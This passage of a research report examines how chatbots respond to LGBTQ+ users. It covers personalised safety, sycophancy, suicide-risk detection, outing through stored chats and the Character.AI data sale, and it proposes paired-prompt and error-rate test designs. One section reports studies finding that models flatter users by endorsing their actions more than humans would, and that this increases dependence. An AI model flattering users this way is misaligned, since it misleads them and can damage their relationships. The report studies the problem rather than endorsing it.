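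The same reply can be safe for one user and harmful to another. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives the example of an answer that would be harmless to most people but could make a depressed user more suicidal. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reply's safety score changes when the scorer knows the user's circumstances. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money, without details about the user. Professionals in those fields then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, first without a client profile and then with one.

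For highly vulnerable clients, the average score for the same replies fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") once the judge had the profile. For clients with low vulnerability, the scores held steady or rose.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether it would help for users to say more about themselves. They added up to five facts about the client to each question, using either the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most important for safety. Neither set fully closed the gap.

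The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's scores against human experts' scores. After reading about a client's debts and illness, o3 may mark down almost any advice. The study did not focus on LGBTQ+ people, but its main point applies to them, because the danger in telling a brother depends on facts about the brother that a frightened teenager may not think to include.

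### Feeling misunderstood and losing trust

A generic reply might also persuade someone that asking for help is pointless. If a teenager finally describes what is happening at home and gets a list of general tips such as journaling, they may decide that nobody will understand and stop asking.

There is little evidence that chatbots' answers make people give up on getting help. Ma and colleagues interviewed only regular users, so they couldn't have found people who had given up. One man who wasn't comfortable with a chatbot's ideas went to Reddit, so he was still looking for help. Hobbs and colleagues surveyed people who avoid chatbots, one of whom feared that a chatbot's wording could push someone going through a major life change into trying a method that wasn't meant for them. But avoiding chatbots doesn't mean giving up on help, and several of these people had friends or relatives they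 would rather ask.

Better evidence that prejudiced replies reduce trust comes from research on other groups. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants viewed ChatGPT conversations that either were unbiased or contained racial or gender disparities in salary. Black Americans and women considered the model more trustworthy after the unbiased conversations, and this greater trust accounted for a stronger intention to use such models. White Americans and men were more inclined to use the model when its prejudice matched their own implicit biases.

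LGBTQ+ people might well react as the Black Americans and women did, but nobody in these experiments was asking for emotional support, and the researchers measured intentions rather than later use. An unfair salary is also fairly easy to recognise. A warm reply that blames someone's distress on being trans may not reduce their trust at all, even though it should.

It is also quite reasonable to lose trust in a chatbot that has given a prejudiced answer. This becomes harmful if the person then ignores good information from the same chatbot or has nowhere else to go.

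### When a chatbot agrees too readily

Some experimental evidence supports the worry that sycophantic chatbots stop people questioning their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who got sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies better and trusted the model more.

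The study measured an effect only on what participants believed and intended. They were members of the general public, and the researchers didn't follow them long enough to learn whether any friendships ended.

This could do more harm to someone who has few supporters. Suppose a trans woman tells a chatbot that her oldest friend used her former name at dinner. If the model agrees that the friend is transphobic, she may cut off one of the few people who would have helped her. People who have often faced rejection have good reason to expect more of it, so this explanation may seem especially convincing to her. But if the model assures her that the friend meant well, it could be excusing someone who has done this on purpose for a year. Since the model has only her short account, it can say that hearing the old name hurts and ask whether this has happened before, without guessing at the friend's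 motives.

### Replacing human support

Ma and colleagues warn that people who rely too much on chatbots may delay getting professional help. This is a reasonable worry, but their interviews don't show that it happened. The gay man who used a chatbot as well as a therapist may have booked fewer sessions as a result, or he may just have used the chatbot for support between sessions.

Some of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents used chatbots as a step toward seeing a professional rather than as a replacement for one. They asked whether their symptoms were serious enough to see someone about, or used the answers to prepare for a conversation about treatment. This use has risks too, because a chatbot that wrongly describes a symptom as minor could discourage someone from seeing a doctor.

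The 2025 study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, measured this more directly. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day also tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, but participants decided how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT took the place of friends.

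The support LGBTQ+ people are most at risk of losing to chatbots may be the company of other LGBTQ+ people, which can reduce the effects of minority stress. One lesbian interviewed in 2023 stuck with her chatbot because she had no friends who would understand her, so it wasn't replacing anyone at that point. It might have made her less inclined to look for such friends or given her the confidence to find some, but we can't tell which from one interview.

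### Suicidal users

Chatbots have become fairly good at recognising obvious danger, but they do worse when the signs are ambiguous. A team led by Ryan McBain tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, and the researchers sent each question to each chatbot 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any very high-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between the three levels in the middle.

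*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) reports a related failure. One test message mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots answered with the names of bridges. They failed to use the necessary context in the sentence before the question, much as ChatGPT had failed to use the word "Afghanistan".

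The best evidence about LGBTQ+ users comes from Goel and colleagues' paired-prompt test, in which a writer's stated identity made little difference to whether a model recognised the risk. But equal error rates can harm one group more if its members are at risk more often. Lissak and colleagues cite US research in which queer young people were three times as likely as their heterosexual peers to have seriously considered attempting suicide. Suppose 5 in every 100 straight teenagers and 15 in every 100 queer teenagers tell a chatbot that they are suicidal, and it misses one in five of these messages from each group. It then misses 1 in every 100 straight teenagers and 3 in every 100 queer teenagers.

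These were all tests of what chatbots wrote, and most used a single message, while real conversations can go on for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so results from single messages may be too favourable. Families have also sued chatbot companies over suicides. In a case filed in 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to his death. Such lawsuits are a serious reason to investigate, but an allegation doesn't establish the cause of a death.

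Trying to help a suicidal teenager can also risk outing them. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. OpenAI may then alert them if it detects signs of self-harm, though they can't read the conversations. These alerts are probably good in most families. But if a boy is suicidal because his parents have threatened to throw him out for being gay, the alert goes to those parents, who will want to know what he has been writing.

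### How a chat can out someone

Outing means revealing a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. A saved chat can out someone in several ways, the simplest being that somebody else picks up the phone and reads it. The man whose mother had gone through his belongings felt safer with a chatbot on his own phone, but that is true only while the phone stays locked. A parent who searches a bedroom may also demand a passcode, and the titles in the app's list of past conversations may be enough to out him.

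Shared accounts create the same problem without anyone snooping. If two sisters share an account with memory turned on and one writes about her girlfriend, the chatbot may draw on those messages when the other asks for help planning a family holiday.

Lissak and colleagues suggest that chatbots could assure teenagers that their information will stay private and won't be stored, or recommend a private browsing mode. The first suggestion is risky because the assurance would often be false. Private browsing keeps the conversation out of the browser's history, but the company running the chatbot still receives every message. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*.

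US law protects the privacy of what people tell chatbots less than many expect. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not the companies behind consumer chatbots. A man who tells his doctor that he is gay has legal protections that he probably lacks when he tells a companion app.

Some of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents feared this kind of exposure, but the researchers don't quote anyone who had been outed by a chatbot record. We can infer the risk from how the products work, but we don't know how often such exposure has happened.

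### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how a company can lose the ability to keep its promises about private conversations. People talk to its characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). After filing for bankruptcy in October 2026, the company planned to auction the platform and its users' data.

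*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) lists the objectors as the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a press release from one of them, California's Rob Bonta. According to the release, the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data also included IP addresses, which can indicate a person's rough location, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some people had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians.

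The attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy it did not sell personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that the only bidder disclosed before the auction was a company set up one day before it was selected.

In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said user data would move to the buyer with the service, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not. This exclusion removes the most alarming part of the plan, but it may not protect someone who came out to a character at 16 and has since turned 18, if the company goes by users' current ages.

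LGBTQ+ users who practised coming out with a character chose to trust one company, and the record will now be held by another that they had no way of judging when they wrote those messages. The sale doesn't mean that anybody will publish the chats, and the buyer may run the service much as before and keep the data just as secure. But a user who lives with hostile relatives, or who worries about what a government might demand from the company, has more to lose from a careless owner than someone who used the app to write fantasy stories.

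### When the alternative is no support

The strongest argument for chatbots is that many LGBTQ+ people have no good alternative. Many of the young people in the Trevor Project's survey who wanted mental health care couldn't get it, and some of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents lived among people who were ignorant of gender-affirming care or hostile to it. Lissak and colleagues quote a Reddit post by a 13-year-old bisexual Christian boy who had always tried to hide his sexuality. He told ChatGPT about it on impulse, called the experience "liberating" and said he had nobody else to talk to.

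For this boy, even a generic reply was probably better than silence, and much better than a relative telling him he was sick. A fair comparison is between a chatbot and the help someone could actually get, which often isn't a skilled therapist who knows about LGBTQ+ issues.

We don't know whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Ma, Lissak, Hobbs and their colleagues did not track LGBTQ+ users' mental health before and after they used a general-purpose chatbot, and neither did the teams that ran the paired-prompt tests. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, participants' symptoms improved. But the participants were adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and staff supervised the conversations, so we can't conclude much from the trial about a closeted teenager using ChatGPT alone.

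The argument that users have nowhere else to turn also supports offering comfort and information much better than it supports advice to act. If the boy gets no advice about telling his parents, he keeps his secret and is about as safe as before, but if he follows bad advice and tells them, he can't take it back. People surrounded by hostility have the best reason to confide in a chatbot, and they are also the most likely to be hurt by advice meant for someone with a tolerant family. ChatGPT could have comforted the 16-year-old lesbian without knowing anything about her brother, but it needed to ask how he felt about gay people before telling her how to come out to him.

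## How to test for both faults

Researchers usually test how a chatbot handles identity in one of two ways, which can give opposite results. In a paired-prompt test, they treat differences between the replies as suspect. On a quality scale, such as the ten-question one from 2024, replies score higher for taking the user's identity into account. A chatbot that never mentioned anyone's identity would pass the paired-prompt test, even if it helped a gay man plan a move to Dubai without warning him that gay sex is illegal there. On the quality scale, a chatbot could score well by discussing minority stress with every gay user, even those who only wanted help with insomnia.

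Most fairness tests favour a chatbot that says nothing about identity. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness questions for language models and found that 32 assumed a model should treat all groups alike. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer depends on a difference between groups in half of them, but not in the other half. One question asks which headgear a shop that bans hats could refuse to allow at a job interview. Under US law it could refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the question wrong.

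GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would score 0.33. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always made models worse at recognising differences that mattered. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made them better at this, but also led them to treat groups differently when they shouldn't have. None of these questions involved emotional support, but the same approach works there. Testers can ask both kinds of question and score them separately.

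### Four versions of a question

Suppose a user writes that his company wants to send him to Dubai for a year, that he is too anxious to sleep, and that he doesn't know what to consider before he agrees. A tester can make four versions of this message by naming either Dubai or Dublin and by including or leaving out the words "I'm gay".

| Destination | With "I'm gay" | With no identity stated |
|---|---|---|
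| Dubai | The reply should explain the legal danger and help him weigh it | The reply should help with the move and the anxiety, without guessing that he is gay |
| Dublin | The reply should help with the move and the anxiety, without blaming the anxiety on his being gay | The same help, without guessing that he is gay |

With many such sets, the tester can calculate two error rates from the messages that state an identity:

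identity ignored = relevant questions where the reply made no use of the identity / all relevant questions

identity raised = irrelevant questions where the reply dwelt on the identity / all irrelevant questions

The messages with no stated identity provide a baseline. If a model warns everyone travelling to Dubai about its laws on gay sex, the warning is useful, but it doesn't show that the model responded to what this man said. If replies to the Dublin message with no stated identity discuss being gay, either the model is guessing the user's identity or the scorer has made a mistake.

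The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as dwelling on an identity. A line about LGBTQ+ groups in Dublin probably shouldn't count, since a newcomer might want it, but a paragraph about how rejection makes gay men anxious should. A reply can also handle a relevant identity badly, for instance by getting the law in Dubai wrong, so accuracy needs a separate score.

Some test questions should seem related to the user's identity without being about it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, includes "baiting" questions of this kind, based on what the chatbot knows about the user. A tester could have a lesbian user ask how to calm her nerves before a speech at her brother's wedding. A model that associates lesbians and weddings with family rejection may start discussing her family instead of helping her calm down.

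### Two models with the same average

Suppose a tester asks two models 100 questions where the user's identity is relevant and 100 where it isn't, and states the identity in every question. The counts below are invented, and the last column shows a model that makes no mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity ignored, out of 100 relevant questions | 36 | 4 | 0 |
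| Identity raised, out of 100 irrelevant questions | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Average error rate | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Replies that used the identity, out of all 200 | 68 | 132 | 100 |

The two models have the same average score but different faults. Model A would give no warning to about a third of gay users going to Dubai. Model B would warn nearly all of them, but it would also offer a theory about their sexuality to about a third of users with ordinary problems.

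The bottom row shows how the usual tests go wrong. If evaluators gave a point for every reply that used the person's identity, Model B would beat the perfect model by 132 to 100. Model A would beat the perfect model if they deducted a point for every such reply, because it would lose 68 points and the perfect model would lose 100.

Wang and colleagues' two measures differ slightly from these error rates. The first is the share of relevant questions on which a model recognises the difference, which is close to 100% minus the rate of ignored identity. The second is the share of the model's differing answers where a difference was warranted. For Model B this would be 96 out of 132, or 73%, but the share depends on the mix of relevant and irrelevant questions. With 1,000 irrelevant questions instead of 100, Model B would raise identity wrongly 360 times, and the share would fall to 96 out of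 456, or 21%. The two error rates would stay the same, which makes them easier to compare between studies. The 21% still matters to users, because if most of their questions have nothing to do with identity, most of Model B's remarks about it will be unwelcome.

Which error does more harm depends on the question. A missing warning about Dubai could put someone in prison, while an unwanted remark about Dublin is mostly irritating. With other questions the unwanted remark is worse, as when a model ignores a question about hallucinations and discusses the user's sexuality. Publishing both rates, with examples of the worst replies, is therefore better than combining them.

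### Who decides when identity matters

The design depends on sorting questions by whether identity is relevant to them, and people won't always agree. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), people judged automatic reply suggestions for messages that contained clues to someone's identity. Some saw no need to adapt a reply when the message wasn't about identity, and one warned against assuming anything at all. A tester could have several people sort the questions before anyone sees a reply. The questions they disagree on would still be worth asking, but shouldn't count towards either error rate.

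Professionally trained raters can still disagree about the quality of a chatbot's replies. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, using the same instructions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when a rating depends almost entirely on who gave it. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm.

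In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts holds. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but testers could easily publish each rater's results separately. If one rater found that a model raised identity unnecessarily in 5% of replies and another found 30%, readers would then see both figures instead of a 17.5% average that matches neither.

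*PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether model judges could tell if a reply used information about the user properly, failed to use it, or used it when it didn't apply. The judges often mistook a failure to use information for the opposite fault, which would make Model A look like Model B. Sorting the questions in advance reduces this risk, because the tester already knows whether a reply should use the identity and the judge has to decide only whether it did.

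A tester can also ask the model whether the user's identity matters to a question, then compare that judgment with its reply to the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, separated these two steps for ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the value-based half of Wang and colleagues' questions. Models sometimes gave the wrong final answer even when given the right decision about whether group differences mattered. A chatbot could likewise identify Dubai as dangerous for a gay man when asked directly, but leave the danger out when he asks for packing tips.

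### What 50 questions can show

Callihoo and colleagues' coders found that responses focused unnecessarily on identity for nine of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions of the questions and none of the straight versions. Because the two versions of each question form a pair, a one-line exact test can check whether this difference could be due to chance. The calculations here are this report's own, based on the published counts.

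Only pairs in which the coders found the fault in one version and not the other provide evidence of a difference, and there were nine. If the stated identity made no difference, each of those nine would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all nine go the same way, in either direction, is

p = 2 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.004

So chance is an unlikely explanation. But coders found discriminatory treatment for only two LGBTQIA+ versions and no straight ones, which gives p = 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, the probability that two coin tosses match. If all the cases go in the same direction, a study needs at least six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since five give p = 0.06.

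| What the coders found | LGBTQIA+ versions | Straight versions | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity acknowledged | 39 | 2 | Less than one in a billion |
| Unnecessary identity focus | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Discriminatory treatment | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two discriminatory replies can still be bad. ChatGPT's reply to the gay man with chronic pain shows that the model can stereotype. But the count can't show that it stereotypes LGBTQIA+ users more often than straight ones.

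A small p also can't correct a flaw in the experiment, such as always running the LGBTQIA+ version last.

The p-value also doesn't measure how common a fault is. Nine out of 50 is 18%, but with so few questions the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. Finding no cases among the 50 straight versions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A tester collecting 150 replies to LGBTQIA+ users would learn more about the overall rate from 150 different questions than from 50 questions run three times each, because replies to the same question share whatever is peculiar about it.

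### Differences among LGBTQ+ identities

Small samples are a bigger problem when researchers compare groups. Callihoo and colleagues divided their 50 questions among gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer and transgender writers, which would be ten each if the split was even. A model that handled all ten questions from bisexual writers perfectly could still get about a quarter of such questions wrong in a larger sample.

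Goel and colleagues tested every identity on every post so they could compare identities. In replies to suicidal writers, Qwen3.5-9B attributed the distress to the writer's identity 9.9% of the time when the writer was trans, 4.0% when the writer was gay and 2.1% when the writer was bisexual. A single figure for all LGBTQ+ users would understate the problem for trans people. The researchers stated only one identity at a time, so the results don't show how models respond to someone who is both Muslim and a lesbian. Testing every combination would take a very large number of replies, but a tester could choose a few combinations that are likely to change the advice.

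A question's relevance also varies between identities. A question about a hospital form that asks for "sex" may matter a great deal to a trans man and not at all to a cisgender gay man. Testers therefore need to sort the questions again for each identity they insert.

### Disclosure that isn't an opening statement

Both teams put the identity in an explicit sentence at the start, and this choice can change the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. For each method, it made 24 comparisons between groups, on tasks such as medical, legal and salary questions. The groups got significantly different answers in 20 of the 24 comparisons when the user's message stated the characteristic outright, in 9 when the only clue was an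 earlier conversation written by a real person, and in 1 when the only clue was a name in the system prompt.

Results from opening statements may therefore exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. However, Weeber and colleagues didn't test sexual orientation, and nearly all their questions required a yes, a no or a number. Their earlier conversations contained no explicit mention of the characteristic. Many LGBTQ+ users do something in between, mentioning a same-sex partner without naming an identity.

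A fuller test would convey the same fact in several ways. A woman could write "I'm a lesbian", mention her girlfriend in passing, or have told the chatbot about her girlfriend a week earlier. If a model raises her sexuality only after the explicit statement, the fault is real, but its true rate is probably lower than the published rates.

A test that relies on names to signal gender can't cover non-binary users, because a name can't convey that someone is non-binary. In Weeber and colleagues' study, answers to non-binary users differed from answers to men, women or both on six of eight tasks, mostly when the users stated their gender.

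### Conversations with several turns

A single reply can't show whether a model recovers from a mistake. Suppose it tells a bisexual man that his insomnia may come from hiding his identity, and he answers that everyone knows and nobody minds. A good model would drop the idea and ask about something else, rather than bring it back two messages later. Goel and colleagues suggest testing whether such explanations persist after the user corrects them. They couldn't test this themselves because their study used only single replies.

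Several teams have built simulated users, played by language models, that could be adapted for this.

- In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 plays users who write short messages and reveal their situation gradually, over at most six turns.
- *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) arranges what a user might reveal in steps. A simulated patient starts with the main complaint and goes on to relevant history, then to anything shameful or stigmatised, and finally to the worry they never say aloud.
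- *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) gives simulated users both a condition and an aim. One has depression and gradually tries to make the chatbot their main emotional support. Clinicians took part in a study to validate the ratings.

Gradual disclosure would be a good way to test whether a chatbot asks questions before it gives advice. A simulated teenager could ask how to come out to her brother but withhold the fact that he hates gay people unless the chatbot asks about him. The tester could then count how often the chatbot asks before advising. A simulated user may answer questions more readily than a frightened teenager would, so a good result would not show that a real person would answer.

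Assistants with memory can have another fault, which appears only across conversations. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether an assistant brings up private information in the wrong setting, such as mentioning a user's interest in facial surgery when recommending a hotel. For someone who isn't out, the equivalent could be a draft email to relatives that mentions a boyfriend. A judge who didn't know that the user wasn't out to those relatives might find the draft reasonable.

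### Other languages and new versions

Goel and colleagues used English posts and mostly American crisis resources, and Callihoo and colleagues also tested only English. Translating their questions would be a start, but the version with no stated identity is hard to write in some languages. In Russian, past-tense verbs show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, so a woman who writes that she fell in love with Anna has already revealed that she loves a woman. Whether identity is relevant to a question can also vary by country, so people who live in each country should sort the questions again.

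Results go out of date when developers replace a model, and Goel and colleagues recommend repeating such audits after each update. The tester should keep the questions, the sorting and the judge the same, and have the judge rescore the old replies alongside the new ones in case the judge has changed. Some questions should stay unpublished, because developers could train on the public ones, deliberately or not.

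The sample also has to be large enough to detect an improvement. If the share of answers that raise identity fell from 18% to 9%, a tester would need about 220 separate questions for each version to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With 50 questions, a developer could miss a improvement of that size, and the count could also fall by chance when nothing had changed.

### Therapists as a standard

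Error rates are only as reliable as the questions and judgements behind them, so some researchers want therapists or LGBTQ+ people to take part in testing. *AffirmativeAI* (Long, Mei and colleagues, 2024), from the same team as the 2023 interviews, proposes an audit that uses therapists. The audit covers an accepting attitude, accurate knowledge of LGBTQ+ people's lives, and action that takes account of the user's safety and context.

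First, therapists with experience of LGBTQ+ clients would answer prompts about situations such as coming out or facing discrimination. The model would then answer the same prompts. Therapists would review the model's replies, and the researchers would score them against the therapists' answers for affirmation, empathy, relevance and accuracy.

This would give evaluators a better basis for comparison than the top Reddit comment. But Long and colleagues published only a proposal, without results, and Jafari and colleagues' findings suggest that if therapists disagree about what a good reply is, a model could lose points merely for differing from the therapist it is compared with. Collecting several therapists' answers to each prompt would show how much good answers can vary.

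Long and colleagues also suggest adapting a questionnaire that measures counsellors' attitudes to lesbian, gay and bisexual clients, such as whether counsellors consider these clients' way of life immoral. This suggestion seems less promising, because models that deny any bias when asked directly can still show it in other tasks.

The proposal doesn't separately measure unnecessary focus on identity, though it draws on the idea that therapists should practise affirmatively with all clients, without first establishing their identities. Adding prompts in which identity is irrelevant, such as one about a deadline, would make this measurement possible. The therapists' answers to these prompts would show how often a skilled person mentions the client's identity when it has no bearing on the problem.

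### An audit by queer researchers

Queer in AI, an organisation of queer people who work on artificial intelligence, tried a different approach at a 2025 conference workshop. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Sixteen queer participants split into four groups, and each examined one kind of system: a mental health chatbot for queer young people, a free chatbot that sells advertising, automated content moderation, and the labelling of hateful text by paid workers.

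Each group had 30 minutes to list harms under four headings, which researchers had developed for risks to children online. The groups also noted the stage of a system's development at which each harm began. Four participants examined the mental health chatbot, which the organisers said was trained on therapy transcripts.

| Category | What it covers | What the group feared from the mental health chatbot |
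|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces or promotes | Replies that repeat old clinical views of queer people as ill |
| Conduct | Behaviour a system makes possible or normal | Companies offering untested chatbots to people in crisis |
| Contact | Connections a system creates or cuts off | Young people choosing a chatbot that agrees with them over professional help |
| Contract | The terms on which people use a system | Privacy policies that users can't understand or challenge |

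The two error rates cover only part of the first row. A tester could send a chatbot thousands of messages without learning what its company does with them. The group examining the free chatbot feared that someone who discussed their sexuality might see advertisements for conversion therapy. Testing only the replies wouldn't reveal those advertisements either. All four groups traced harms to decisions made before anyone trained a model, such as what the system was for and whose data it would use.

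Pranav and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The participants all came from one conference and had technical backgrounds, so they may have noticed different things from a teenager who uses a chatbot. The shared worksheet may have led the groups towards similar conclusions. The groups discussed kinds of system and didn't test any actual product, so the harms in the table are plausible but weren't observed.

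Most importantly, the researchers didn't compare their findings with a technical audit of the same systems, so they acknowledge that they can't show that queer participants find harms that technical auditors miss. To find out, someone could give an LGBTQ+ team and a team of technical auditors the same working chatbot and the same amount of time, then try to reproduce the faults each team reports. If the LGBTQ+ team found faults that the auditors missed, testers could write new questions based on those faults and measure how often the faults occur.

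## What designers have tried and proposed

A developer who finds that a chatbot gives LGBTQ+ users generic replies can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. Changing what it asks, what it remembers and where it refers people takes longer, and building a separate tool and testing it on real users can take years. Rewriting the instructions is also one of the few changes that anyone has compared with an unchanged chatbot.

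### The "Guided Supporter" prompt

In their 2024 study, Lissak and colleagues put a prompt of roughly 300 words, the "Guided Supporter" prompt, before each teenager's Reddit post when they sent it to ChatGPT. The prompt lists 11 things to do and five to avoid. Among other things, the model should validate the writer's feelings, ask about their family, culture and religion, point them to supportive people and organisations, and keep the reply short. The human evaluators scored both these replies and ChatGPT's ordinary ones from 0 to 1.

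| Trait | ChatGPT | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mental status | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Emotional validation | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Personal and sociocultural circumstances | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy and resources | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Support networks | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The prompted replies sounded much better but were only a little more personal. The evaluators gave a full "yes" on personal circumstances to 8% of them and to 7% of the ordinary replies. Nearly all the gain came from ratings shifting from "no" to "partially". One evaluator noticed more emojis, more follow-up questions and fewer lists of instructions, which can make a reply feel warmer without making its advice fit any better.

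The score for support networks fell even though the prompt included an instruction to suggest them. Lissak and colleagues found that the prompted version tended to keep the conversation going instead of sending the teenager to other people. The instruction to be brief may have made this worse, since a question to the teenager can take the place of a suggestion to contact a supportive relative or a youth group. Chance may also have contributed. If we treat the 80 replies in each group as separate samples, the drop of 0.08 is only slightly larger than its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, while the gain in authenticity is nearly four times its standard error.

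One teenager in the study wrote that they couldn't be trans because nobody they knew would support them. With the prompt, instead of listing seven suggestions, ChatGPT asked whether the teenager had considered seeing a specialist in gender identity and whether they had a friend or relative they trusted. These are mostly suggestions phrased as questions. Neither would reveal what the teenager's parents believe or which country the teenager lives in, and in asking the second, ChatGPT overlooked what the teenager had just said.

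The prompt also follows the evaluators' ten questions closely, so it in effect told ChatGPT how its answers would be scored, and a higher score doesn't prove that a teenager would be better off. Lissak and colleagues also tried the prompt on GPT-3.5, using GPT-4 to rate the responses, and the score for support networks rose from 0.56 to 0.85. But GPT-4 also recorded a rise on that trait for ChatGPT, where the human evaluators had recorded a fall, so we can't tell from its ratings whether other models would have the same problem.

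Running the prompt costs almost nothing. Its main risk is that a model told to look for minority stress could focus on a lesbian student's identity when she only wants to sleep before her exams. The researchers didn't test for this, and nobody seems to have repeated the human ratings with a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Asking before advising

No teenager answered the questions in those prompted replies, so the study counted what the questions replaced but could not measure their main benefit, which would be better advice in the next reply.

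Wu and colleagues tested that next step in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), though not specifically with LGBTQ+ users. They wrote scenarios in which people ask for help with sensitive problems, such as their health or a relationship, and paired each with facts about the person's life. Giving six models those facts raised their average safety score by 43%. They then built a system that chooses which facts to ask for and stops when it has enough. It improved scores by up to 32% while asking an average of 2.7 questions, so a few well-chosen questions may bring much of the benefit of knowing someone's full background. However, the answers came from prepared profiles, and a frightened teenager may not reply so readily.

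Models don't reliably ask such questions without being told to. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scored models' health conversations against criteria written by doctors, and asking for missing context was one of the weaker areas.

The review *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* cites a study in which users were most likely to answer questions that offered several options, less likely to answer yes-or-no questions, and least likely to answer open ones. However, open questions assume the least about the user, so a chatbot could ask one first and offer a few options if the user seems stuck, including "I'd rather not say".

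That last option matters because Lissak and colleagues want users to decide how quickly to disclose things. A chatbot can help by explaining why it is asking and still offering something useful if they decline to answer.

### One exchange, rewritten

In one of the 2023 conversations that Lissak and colleagues published, a boy at an all-male school wrote that he had fallen in love with another boy there and wanted to ask him out. ChatGPT congratulated him and advised him to get to know the boy, find shared interests, watch for signs of interest, choose a private setting and be honest about his feelings. The reply didn't address whether the other boy liked boys, or what might happen if the rest of the school found out.

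A better exchange (invented for illustration) could start with one question: "That's exciting, and probably nerve-racking too. Do people at your school know you like boys? Knowing would help me suggest something safe, but you don't have to answer."

Suppose he answers that nobody knows, and that some pupils beat up a boy last year over a rumour that he was gay. The chatbot could then reply: "I'd wait before telling him how you feel, because you can't take it back if he tells other people. You could invite him to do something friends would do anyway, and notice how he talks about gay people. Is there anyone you trust who could help you think about this?"

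The answer to the first question changes the advice. If everyone at school already knew and nobody minded, the original tips would have been mostly fine. The last question turns the conversation towards someone who could actually be there for him, which avoids the weakness of the "Guided Supporter" replies.

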